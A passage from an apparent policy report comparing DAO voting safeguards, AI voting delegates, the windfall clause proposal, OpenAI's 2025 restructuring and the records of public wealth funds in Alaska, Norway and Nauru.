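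Gitcoin's own DAO used delegated token voting instead. In March 2024, three delegates held more than half of the delegated votes, according to Feichtinger and colleagues. Recent votes had used about 3% of the token supply. Gitcoin's grants therefore show that quadratic rules can help decide which projects to fund, but not that they can protect a treasury.

Quadratic voting also has problems that identity checks don't solve. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, published in 2025, finds that it can do worse than ordinary voting when members don't know whether a proposal is good. A few members may have useful information from studying the proposal, but the rising price of extra votes discourages them from casting enough to convey it. Quadratic voting also makes bribery easier. Under the square-root rule, one person needs 10,000 tokens to cast 100 votes, while 100 people can cast as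 many with one token each, so a briber gets far more votes per token by paying small holders. Xia and colleagues describe a proposal to address this by combining quadratic voting with token locks, though only numerical examples support it so far.

### Reputation and a second chamber

Some DAOs base votes on reputation points, which members earn by contributing and normally can't sell. A wealthy outsider therefore can't quickly buy control. Forkast's *How to Avoid DAO Apathy and Power Struggles* presents such systems as a way to have people earn voting rights rather than buy them.

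Xia and colleagues summarize a 2025 comparison by Jungnickel and colleagues of token-based, reputation-based and share-based DAOs. In share-based DAOs, members vote with membership shares, and acquiring shares often requires the existing members' approval. Voting power was less concentrated in reputation-based and share-based DAOs than in token-based ones, but participation was low in all three. A small, organized group can still win a vote that most members ignore, even if nobody in the group is rich.

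Somebody also has to decide what earns reputation. If forum posts count, members can post more often or have AI write their posts. If a committee awards the points, it decides who gets votes. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) warns that measuring and updating reputation opens new ways to attack a DAO, and that neither reputation nor time held fully solves the problem of fake accounts. In a fund meant for everyone, reputation would also be unfair, because people with spare time and technical skills would gain votes over money that belongs equally to everyone else.

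Optimism, a network that makes Ethereum transactions cheaper, has combined a Token House, which gives one vote per token, with a Citizens' House, which gives one vote to each person with citizenship. Two houses are safer than one only for decisions that need both, because an attacker then has to win two contests. On the earlier figures, buying enough tokens might cost $5 million and renting enough personal accounts $9 million, for a total of $14 million. If either house could approve the payment alone, the attacker would spend only $5 million.

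The case for a check on Optimism's token holders was strong. Feichtinger and colleagues found that, as of March 2024, recent votes had used only 1.1% of the token supply, and that one address owned more tokens than all holders had delegated. A second chamber of citizens can be useful even if these figures don't improve, because it can block what token holders approve. But it can also block good decisions, and somebody must choose the citizens. If the organization that runs the network picks them, its critics may reasonably doubt their independence.

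### Helping people choose delegates

A DAO could keep delegation and help members choose better delegates. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) collected forum discussions from 14 DAOs and linked forum names to blockchain addresses where possible. It used a language model to work out what each person cared about, then compared this with how delegates had behaved. It found that delegates often did not share the priorities of the people they represented.

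Messias and Ide partly blame website design. Tally listed delegates by voting power by default, so those who already had the most votes appeared first and attracted more. They suggest matching people with delegates by interest, much as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat website compares a voter's opinions with those of political parties. This would cost little and take no votes away from anyone. But the evidence comes from people who post on forums. The 14 forums had about 20,000 accounts in total, and most people posted only once. Members who never post leave much less information for matching.

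Another possibility is to hide how many votes each delegate has. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) models this with ballots from a vote on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau. In the simulation, nonvoters delegate their votes, and they are more likely to choose popular delegates when they can see who is popular. This herding is an assumption of the model, since nobody delegated in the real vote. Secrecy would also make it harder for members to notice that one delegate had gained enough votes to control the DAO.

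Too much delegation can lead to worse decisions even if every delegate is honest and well informed. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a correct answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. Their majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 80% of the time, the group is right only 80% of the time. If three such experts judge independently and each hold a third of the votes, the group is right about 90% of the time. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) likewise explains that delegation can do worse than direct voting because a few popular people's mistakes can decide the result.

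People seem prone to this. Xia and colleagues found in two experiments that participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than when everyone voted. Other theoretical work reaches more favorable conclusions about delegation, if people tend to delegate to someone better informed and no delegate becomes too powerful. Limiting the votes one delegate can hold would help, but only where the DAO can tell whether two delegates are the same person.

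### What each safeguard blocks

Changing who votes takes time and may not work, so DAOs also limit what a successful vote can do. Feichtinger and colleagues review many such safeguards. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on those that prevent attackers from using borrowed votes.

| Safeguard | Takeover it can block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before voting starts | Votes borrowed through a flash loan | Buying tokens and waiting |
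| Time-weighted votes | Tokens bought shortly before a vote | Patient attackers and long-standing large holders |
| Timelock | A harmful proposal that someone notices and can stop | Proposals that nobody reads or can cancel |
| Spending cap | Emptying the treasury in one payment | Repeated smaller thefts |
| Objection period | A surprise vote just before the deadline | An attacker with a secure majority |
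| Right to leave with a share | A majority taking the minority's money | Thefts too fast for anyone to leave |
| Veto | Any proposal the veto holders recognize as harmful | Abuse or mistakes by the veto holders |

A timelock protects members only if they notice a harmful proposal and can cancel it or withdraw their money before it takes effect. The delay must also apply to any proposal to shorten it, a safeguard that Term Finance lacked. Long delays slow urgent repairs as well as attacks.

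Time-weighted voting counts how long someone has held tokens as well as how many they have. Wango and colleagues propose recording every balance at regular intervals and weighting each record. With 50 equally weighted weekly records, someone who bought 10 million tokens a week before the vote would have the voting power of only 200,000 tokens. This would have made BonkDAO's treasury far more expensive to take. But the system rewards the founders and investors who got their tokens first, and does little to protect a new DAO where nobody has held tokens for long. Wango and colleagues would let the community or a central party adjust the weights, so an attacker who gained control of that decision could restore the voting power of newly bought tokens.

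A spending cap makes a takeover less profitable instead of more difficult. In the earlier example, outvoting the members cost about $5 million and the treasury held $50 million. If the DAO could spend only 1% of the original treasury a month, the attacker would get $500,000 in the first month and need ten months to recover the $5 million. Members would have time to respond, and the attacker would have to keep winning votes. The cap has to apply to all proposals combined, or an attacker could submit a hundred payments of 1% on the same day. It must also cover every way of moving money out of the treasury, including changes to the code. The drawback is that the DAO could not make a large payment quickly, even if nearly all members wanted it.

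Lido, a service for earning interest on ETH, protects itself against last-minute votes with an objection period. After the main vote, members can vote against a proposal or change their vote from yes to no, but nobody can add a yes vote. This gives opponents time to respond to an attacker who waits until the deadline to vote, but it works only if enough of them are paying attention.

Members who fear a hostile majority could instead leave with their share of the treasury. A large group at Nouns, a DAO that sells digital art, did this by moving to a new version of the DAO, from which each member could withdraw their share. This kind of exit protects minorities even when they can't win a vote. It is less suitable for a permanent fund, because every departure takes money out, and a company stake or a building may be hard to divide.

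A veto is the most flexible safeguard, because veto holders can respond to an attack that nobody predicted. But it also returns power to a few named people, such as any five members of a nine-person council. An attacker may threaten or bribe them, a government may order them to act, and the DAO's members may discover too late that they trusted the wrong person. Members of Wonderland, another DAO, learned that their anonymous treasury manager was a convicted criminal. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest a weaker veto that extends the vote instead of canceling the proposal, so the DAO's members have more time and still make the decision.

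Administrators need limits too. Wango and colleagues describe an April 2025 attack on UPCX, which already had a delay on user withdrawals. The attacker got control of an administrator's wallet and changed the withdrawal code, bypassing the delay. UPCX responded by requiring five of nine people to approve administrative actions. This is safer than relying on one person, but it means a DAO's members are trusting a committee, as the owners of a conventional fund do.

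### AI delegates

Most small holders don't vote because reading proposals takes more effort than their vote is worth, and AI could change that. Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could watch for relevant proposals and alert their users or vote as instructed. An agent could also read the code of every proposal, including the kind of instructions that human voters overlooked in several takeovers. If voting carefully cost a fraction of a cent, it would be worthwhile even for someone with very few tokens.

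*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs, including Uniswap and Lido. The system gave a language model each proposal, along with its forum discussion, voting pattern and market data, and asked it to choose the option that would most help the organization's long-term growth. The model's choice matched the actual result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Without the discussion and the running vote count, it still matched 91.7% of the time.

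This result is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the votes were one-sided. On the median proposal, 99% of the voting power went to the winning option. On 156 close votes, where the winner had no more than 60%, the model matched the result only 54% of the time. For close votes with two main options, the figure was 58%, not much better than a coin toss. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the 76.6% is an average across voters. The paper's breakdown by type of proposal implies that humans matched the result about 88% of the time, which would make the AI's advantage about 4 percentage points rather than 16.

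A model can match the results of votes without voting well. If a few large holders usually decide the outcome, it can score highly by agreeing with them. On close votes, the model sided more often with the majority of people than with the majority of tokens, which is mildly encouraging. But token prices rose after only about half of the decisions it supported, roughly the same share as for the decisions the DAOs actually made. The model was also told to pursue the organization's growth, while a member might care more about a reliable payment.

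The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Current models are far more capable and would probably be better at understanding complex proposals and finding hidden code. Improvement is less certain on close votes, because many of those depend on what members want, and finding that out requires asking them, even with a better model.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis, looks more directly at whether AI can represent people. It tested "digital twins", models that stand in for individual citizens. When fewer than 30% of people had given their views, adding digital twins to a random sample gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone. In a separate test, AI agents representing lawmakers wrote statements that reflected a wider range of opinions than official party communications, but mainly for parties on the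 left and in the center. A system with this bias would represent some members better than others. Digital twins also need detailed information about people's political views, which someone else could use to manipulate those people.

AI systems for DAO governance are still experimental. Xia and colleagues reviewed five, all published in 2024 or 2025, and found that none had run in a working DAO with real money at stake. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes introducing AI in stages. First, people would score the options against agreed criteria. AI agents would then suggest scores, but people would still make the final decision. Eventually, agents might take over the whole process. The middle stage offers much of the benefit at lower risk, since an AI system can read everything and warn members without being able to spend their money.

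The greatest risk is many people relying on the same model. A million members may each believe they have their own delegate, but if the same model advises all of them, its mistakes will not cancel out. An attacker could privately test thousands of versions of a proposal until the model approved one, then submit it to the DAO. The company that supplies the model could also change how a million people vote with a single update, whether or not it meant to. High turnout would then be falsely reassuring, because the votes would look independent.

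A DAO could require members to use several different models, or limit the share of votes that AI agents may cast. Xia and colleagues treat such a limit as a basic condition for safe governance but find that no current DAO enforces one. To enforce it, a DAO would have to distinguish people from software and stop one operator from running many agents. That again requires reliable proof of personhood, and even a verified person can let an AI agent use their account.

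## How would a windfall clause collect and distribute the money?

Better voting rules can protect money that a fund already has, but they don't bring money in. Under a windfall clause, AI companies would promise in advance to pay into the fund. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the idea. It explains in detail how much a company would owe and why US law would allow the promise, but only sketches who would receive the money.

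### How much a company would owe

The clause would work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the annual profit inside its bracket. The brackets depend on the company's pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues apply illustrative rates to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. Both figures are in 2010 dollars.

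| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5 trillion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The company would give away $488.12 billion, or about 9.8% of its profits. Shared equally among 10 billion people, that comes to about $49 each for the year. The total could pay for a lot of targeted aid, but $49 a person is far too little for a basic income.

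Each higher rate applies only to profit above its threshold, so a company always keeps more money by earning more. Tying the brackets to gross world product prevents economic growth from turning ordinary profits into a "windfall". After several years of making the small payments due below the 1% mark, a company would find it hard to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding. These payments would also let the recipients practice handling modest sums.

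O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned enough to reach the 20% rate. At the time, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had profits high enough to reach even the 1% rate. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing.

### Why a company might sign

A company could gain goodwill from customers, employees and governments as soon as it signed the clause, but would pay only if the windfall arrived. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. They also argue that a company with enormous profits would face pressure for heavy taxes or even nationalization, so it may not keep all of those profits even without the clause.

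That fear has a precedent. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large payment for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company had made.

The promise is also cheap while a windfall is unlikely and far off. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onward. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments would be worth $64.9 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them would cost about $649 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year.

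This reasoning gets weaker as AI improves. If a company has a 10% chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, the same method puts the cost of signing at about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this and called the project time-sensitive, because a company with a clear path to a windfall has more to lose by signing. This also means that companies are easier to recruit when they are unlikely ever to pay.

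### Why US law would probably allow it

Company directors must act in the company's interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop them from giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies. Courts there generally defer to directors' business decisions but expect gifts to charity to be "reasonable". As a guide, they use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which was 10% of taxable income. Under the illustrative rates, a company with profits above about 2% of gross world product would have to give away more than this limit.

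O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax, although the company's valuation earlier that year was only $100 million. The options looked reasonable when Facebook issued them, and their later value did not make them improper.

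Shareholders would also normally have only three years from the signing to challenge the clause, and later payments would not restart that period. Even if a challenge had merit, a court would be reluctant to cancel the rights of a charity that had done nothing wrong.

The argument is convincing for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but no court has ruled on a contract like this. The argument also depends on the low expected cost that makes signing attractive, so directors who signed when enormous profits were already likely would have a much weaker defense.

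### How a company could avoid paying

The organization due to receive the money, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor, would be the other party to the contract and could sue if the company didn't pay. They consider several ways around the promise:

- **Moving profits to another company in the same group.** The clause could bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries.
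- **Paying shareholders first.** Dividends have to come out of what remains after a company's debts, and these would include a legally binding windfall payment.
- **Selling the AI business to a company that hasn't signed.** The sale price would itself count as profit, so shareholders would lose out unless the buyer paid at least what the business was worth before any donations.

A company could also shrink its profits, which is easier than hiding them, by spending heavily on research and equipment. Its shareholders could still benefit from a rising share price. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's market value instead, which managers have less reason to push down. But the company could then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

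The hardest problem is enforcement, because a company large enough to owe the money would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. It could hire the best lawyers, lobby for new laws or bribe officials. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures all depend on a government willing to enforce a judgment.

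Paying in shares might help. The company could give the distributor bonds that turn into shares once profits reach the threshold, so the distributor would already hold its claim when the windfall came. The shares would carry no votes, so the public would gain money but no control over the AI.

### Would competitors sign, and stay signed?

A company that signs the clause alone may struggle to raise money, because investors can earn more from a rival that hasn't promised to give anything away. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) avoid this problem by assuming that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. They then ask when signing would be in each company's interest.

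In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, companies race to develop very powerful AI. Each company chooses how safe to be, but safety slows it down and only the fastest wins. The winner's safety level equals the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to a company, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth 0. The difference between 1 and 0.5 tempts each company to cut safety. Under the clause, the winner donates a share *p* of its prize. If companies value donated money at 80% of money they keep, then without a disaster

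winner's payoff = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.8

loser's payoff = (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 0.8

If the winner donates half, it gets 0.9 and the loser gets 0.65, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. If it donates everything, both companies get 0.8 and neither gains by cutting safety to finish first.

Signing benefits a company if it values the added safety more than the lost profit. In the paper's main two-company example, the equations give a 23% chance of disaster and an average payoff of 0.58 without a clause. Pledging the whole windfall removes the danger, so both companies would sign if they valued donated money at more than 58% of money they kept. The clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. With five companies, the chance of disaster without a clause rises to 45%, and they would sign if they valued donated money at more than 33% of money they kept.

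Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but their equations support this less well for the leader. A company with a big enough lead can be completely safe and still win, so the clause costs it money without making it any safer. This happens about 56% of the time in the two-company example. If both companies had pledged everything, the leader would get 0.8 with the clause and 1 without it. It would therefore gain by withdrawing, and a court would have to hold it to its promise.

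The model assumes a race with one winner and a disaster that hurts every company equally. If several companies can succeed, each has less to fear from losing, so it gains less from a clause that shares the winner's prize. The result is best read as a reason to ask companies to sign early, before anyone knows which one will lead.

### Who would receive and control the money

O'Keefe and colleagues propose four tests for a distributor. *Effectiveness* means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. *Accountability* means preventing the people in charge from quietly favoring themselves or their friends, for example by requiring two people to approve each payment and letting outsiders review it. *Legitimacy* means giving everyone some say, perhaps through elections or a right to sue. *Firm buy-in* means making the arrangement attractive enough for companies to sign, possibly by giving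 them some influence over the spending.

These aims can conflict. Equal cash payments are easy to defend as fair, but O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that some health programs, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar. Letting a company influence the spending may persuade it to sign, but it also makes the distributor less independent. An appendix to their proposal sketches three bodies that could distribute the money.

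| Body | Who would control it | Who would benefit | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Managers with expertise in fields such as public health and economics | People helped by the projects it funds | Several managers approve each grant, and an outside group can sue them |
| Windfall Trust | Trustees | Every living person, or every adult, equally | Beneficiaries can enforce the trustees' legal duties |
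| AI for Good Fund | A board that might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives | People helped by AI projects that serve the United Nations' development goals | The board can pay only specialist teams, which choose how to spend the money |

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund has the most detailed safeguards. Its managers would live in different countries, could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own country, and might vote anonymously. A limit on how much any one country could receive would reduce the damage from a corrupt decision. But the managers would still be experts deciding for everyone else, so the design is stronger on effectiveness than on legitimacy.

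The Windfall Trust is closest to a universal dividend. Its trustees could also invest for people born later, or offer to buy the company that paid in, perhaps with the consent of most living beneficiaries. A buyout would return some of the money to the company's investors, which might make them more willing to accept the clause. The trustees would also have to manage a conflict, because overpaying for the company would take money from the beneficiaries.

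The sketches leave open who would choose the first managers or trustees, how the world would elect representatives to the AI for Good Fund, and whether poorer countries should get more. O'Keefe and colleagues also put off the question of how to run a trust for billions of people. These decisions are among the most important in the scheme, because a company that signed before they were settled would be promising money without specifying who would receive it.

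A DAO could use smart contracts to divide the Windfall Trust's payments and publish every transfer, and its members could vote on which projects to fund. But it would need the same register of real people as the trust, and its members, unlike trustees, would have no legal duty to act for the beneficiaries.

If members controlled the money directly, an attacker could rent unused accounts to outvote them. It would be safer to let members choose among projects that trustees had already checked.

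### Is the threshold too high?

The Collective Intelligence Project objects that a windfall clause would pay out only after wealth had become extremely concentrated. It points to the Bell System, the US telephone monopoly that the government broke up. Bell's revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of world output. A company with *profits* of 1% of world output would be much larger, so governments might split, regulate or nationalize it before it owed much. If they didn't, it might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

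O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause is meant for one extreme scenario and that other policies should deal with the rest. They also doubt that competition law would always apply, because US law allows a company to become a monopoly by making better products. Both points are fair, but the clause still wouldn't help people who lose their jobs while AI profits are below the threshold.

The clause also applies to each company's profits separately. If five AI companies each earned 0.9% of gross world product, they would earn 4.5% of it together but owe only 0.04% of it, or about $107 billion in a $268 trillion economy. A single company earning 4.5% would owe about $1.9 trillion, nearly 18 times as much. A competitive industry could therefore automate much of the world's work and share very little of the profit. Adding the signatories' profits together would fix this, but each company's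 bill would then depend on how much its rivals earned.

The rates may be too low as well. A company earning 10% of gross world product would owe about 18% of its profits. (The Collective Intelligence Project puts the payment at less than 2% of profits, but the payment is 1.81% of world output, not of profits.) In defense of the modest rates, the payments would come on top of ordinary taxes, and higher rates would give companies more reason to refuse or cheat. The threshold is the more serious weakness, because no company will pay if none reaches it. Laws that compel payment could set a lower threshold and cover companies that would never volunteer.

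### What if the winner chooses the charity?

A windfall clause could make an AI race worse if it let the winning company's chief executive control the donations, because the executive would have more reason to race even though the shareholders would have less. Suppose the executive owns 2% of a company that earns $5 trillion. Their share would be $100 billion without a clause. If the clause required the company to donate $488 billion, their share would fall to about $90 billion, but by directing the donation as well they would control about $578 billion.

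This would also undo the safety benefit in Bova and colleagues' model. The clause reduces the pressure to win because the losers value the donations too. The losers would value the donations much less if the winner could spend the money on its own projects or on political influence.

An independent distributor avoids the problem, and all three bodies that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch are separate from the company that pays. But the company should not be free to appoint the distributor's leaders just before the money arrives. Another option is to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. That would give the chief executive less power, but shareholders who already give to charity could cut their other gifts, leaving the total unchanged.

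### Giving people a stake earlier

The Collective Intelligence Project favors "predistribution", which means spreading ownership and opportunity before a windfall rather than dividing the proceeds afterward. Its suggestions include helping more people own shares in AI companies, pooling computing power between countries, supporting open-source AI, and favoring tools that make workers more capable over tools that replace them. The political argument for this approach is that people without wealth or useful work would have little power to make a company keep its promise to share a windfall.

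Early ownership also has a financial advantage, because the owners would not have to wait for profits to reach a threshold or depend on a promise to donate. Leaving tax aside, if a company paid out all its profits, a 10% stake would bring in $500 billion from profits of $5 trillion, about the same as the windfall clause. From profits of $50 billion, the stake would bring in $5 billion and the clause would bring in nothing. However, the owners would also share the losses if the company failed.

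But someone has to pay for that stake. Encouraging AI companies to list on a stock exchange mostly helps people who have savings to invest. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a fund that would buy shares on everyone's behalf, but warn that large stakes would be extremely expensive and that directors could block a buyer from acquiring more than 10% or 15% of a company. Shared computing power and better tools would reach people without savings, but would give them no claim on the leading companies' profits.

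Early ownership is better where a company or government is willing to provide the shares, because it works in a much wider range of futures. A windfall clause costs a company less at the start and might be possible where a transfer of shares is not. The Collective Intelligence Project treats the approaches as complementary.

### Where things stand in 2026

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI, which helped fund O'Keefe and colleagues' work, once had something similar. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they invested.

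In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would drop this structure, and Fortune (2025) reported that the cap on profits would end. In a letter to employees (OpenAI 2025), Sam Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to supply its services. Investors are less likely to provide such sums if a cap limits their returns.

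The change took effect in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion.

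In a hypothetical company, investors put in $10 billion and can receive up to $1 trillion, after which everything goes to a charity. If the company eventually pays out $500 billion, the charity gets nothing under this cap, but it would get $130 billion if it had switched to a 26% stake. If the company pays out $5 trillion, the charity gets $4 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion from the stake. The stake is better for the charity in most ordinary futures and worse in an extreme windfall, though a warrant like OpenAI's would make up some of the difference.

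By the end of 2025, the foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. A New York Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), notes that the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and that its stake almost certainly grew in 2026. A windfall clause would have produced nothing so far. EconoTimes put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in November 2026. Even if all of that were profit, it would be less than half the profit at which the company would start to owe money under the illustrative brackets.

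The foundation has yet to distribute most of this wealth. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. It aims to spend $1 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Taylor has described an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. To spend that much, the foundation would probably have to sell shares or borrow against them. Selling may become easier if OpenAI goes public, and Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially to do so in June 2026.

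The foundation also falls short of the independence that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted. It appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, which gives a charity unusual power over an AI company. But when the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI planned for only one more to serve solely on the foundation's board within a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other nonprofits were concerned about the foundation's independence and accountability. The public has no vote on who runs the foundation, and nobody is entitled to a share of its money.

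## How have public wealth funds held up, and what is proposed for AI?

A public wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns for its people. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it belongs to a government that voters can replace, and the state can fill it by taxing companies instead of relying on voluntary contributions. Such funds also have a much longer record than DAOs. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) traces them to the mid-19th century, when Texas began using money from land sales to pay for schools. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the most ambitious AI proposal of 2026, counts more than 100 funds in 67 countries today.

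### Who owns, who invests and who spends

In well-run funds, a legislature or finance ministry, acting for the public, decides what the fund is for and how much risk it may take, and leaves the choice of investments to professional managers. A spending rule limits how much the government can withdraw each year, which prevents politicians from taking extra money before an election.

The spending rule matters most over the long run. Apart from new deposits, a fund's real value changes each year by its return after inflation minus the share withdrawn. If a fund earns 4% a year after inflation, it keeps its value by spending 4%, but loses half of it in about 17 years by spending 8%. In many DAOs, a single vote can change the fund's purpose, rewrite its limits and send the money out.

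### Alaska kept its fund but cut the dividend

In 1976, as oil money was about to arrive, Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state constitution lets the fund invest this principal but bars the legislature from spending it. Changing that would take a two-thirds vote in each house and voters' approval. A simple majority therefore can't vote to divide up the principal, as DigixDAO's members did with their whole treasury. The fund's accumulated earnings are much less protected, because legislators can spend them with a simple majority.

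A state corporation with its own trustees manages the investments. Since 1982 Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The original plan would have paid longtime residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, so everyone who qualifies gets the same amount. Under the traditional formula, the state took 21% of the fund's total income over five years, which is about one average year's income, and divided half of it among eligible residents.

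In 2016, low oil prices left Alaska with a budget gap of several billion dollars. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, and each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously sided with the state. Alaska's constitution generally bars the legislature from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court found that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The legislature therefore has to fund the dividend each year from the same budget as schools and roads, and the governor can veto it.

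A 2018 law then limited yearly withdrawals from the earnings to 5.25% of the fund's average value over five years, falling to 5% from the 2022 fiscal year. Using an average smooths out jumps in the stock market. The limit helps preserve the fund, but it doesn't protect the dividend, because the same withdrawal has to fund both the dividend and state services. The legislature left the old dividend formula in the law but has not followed it.

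The Senate bill lists the payments since then as $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund was worth more than $80 billion in mid-2025, or about $110,000 per resident. Its withdrawal for fiscal year 2026 was about $3.8 billion, and the $1,000 dividends used less than a fifth of that.

Voters have had only limited success in defending the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed using the fund's earnings for government services, and for years politicians were reluctant to try. After the 2016 cut, Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy governor on a promise of full dividends, but legislators repeatedly declined to pay them. The state constitution has preserved the fund for future Alaskans, but it doesn't guarantee current residents a particular share.

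### Norway's 3% rule

Norway's fund supports the national budget, so Norwegians receive the money as public services and lower taxes rather than as individual dividends. Parliament created the fund in 1990 to invest the state's oil and gas income. The finance ministry sets the investment strategy, and the central bank, Norges Bank, carries it out through a separate investment arm. Parliament debates the ministry's yearly report on the fund and approves major changes. Money can leave the fund only if parliament votes to transfer it to the national budget.

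Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a rule that they should, over time, spend no more of the country's oil fund than its expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The rule lets a government spend more in a recession and expects it to spend less in a boom. Spending from the fund went above 3% during the 2020 pandemic. The rule has lasted without constitutional enforcement because the main parties accept it and voters can see when a government departs from it.

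Zuckerman puts the fund at well over $2 trillion in August 2026, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Spending 3% of that each year would provide about $11,700 per citizen.

The fund invests only abroad, so a Norwegian minister can't use it to rescue a failing local employer. It invests in thousands of companies and may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any one listed company. Spreading the money doesn't prevent losses, and the fund lost 14% of its value in 2022. But a government that withdraws around 3% a year doesn't have to sell a large part of its investments when prices are low.

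### Nauru and Malaysia

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, had the same reason to save as Norway. After independence in 1968, it took over its phosphate mines and put part of the income into the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust, which was supposed to support the islanders once the phosphate ran out. The trust was worth an estimated A$1.3 billion in 1991 and an estimated A$138 million in 2002, a loss of almost 90%.

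Bad investments caused some of the damage. Nauru put money into hotels, office towers and a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. The larger problem was that the government kept spending more than it earned and borrowed against the trust's property. The trustees depended on the same politicians who wanted the money, and islanders had no regular public accounts showing how much was left. In 2004 creditors forced the sale of Nauru House, a Melbourne skyscraper and the trust's best-known asset.

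Nauru opened a new trust fund in 2015. Australia and Taiwan contributed and had seats on the committee that oversaw it. The plan was to leave the money invested until the 2030s. This arrangement makes it harder for a Nauruan government to raid the fund, but the committee seats give foreign governments influence over the islanders' savings.

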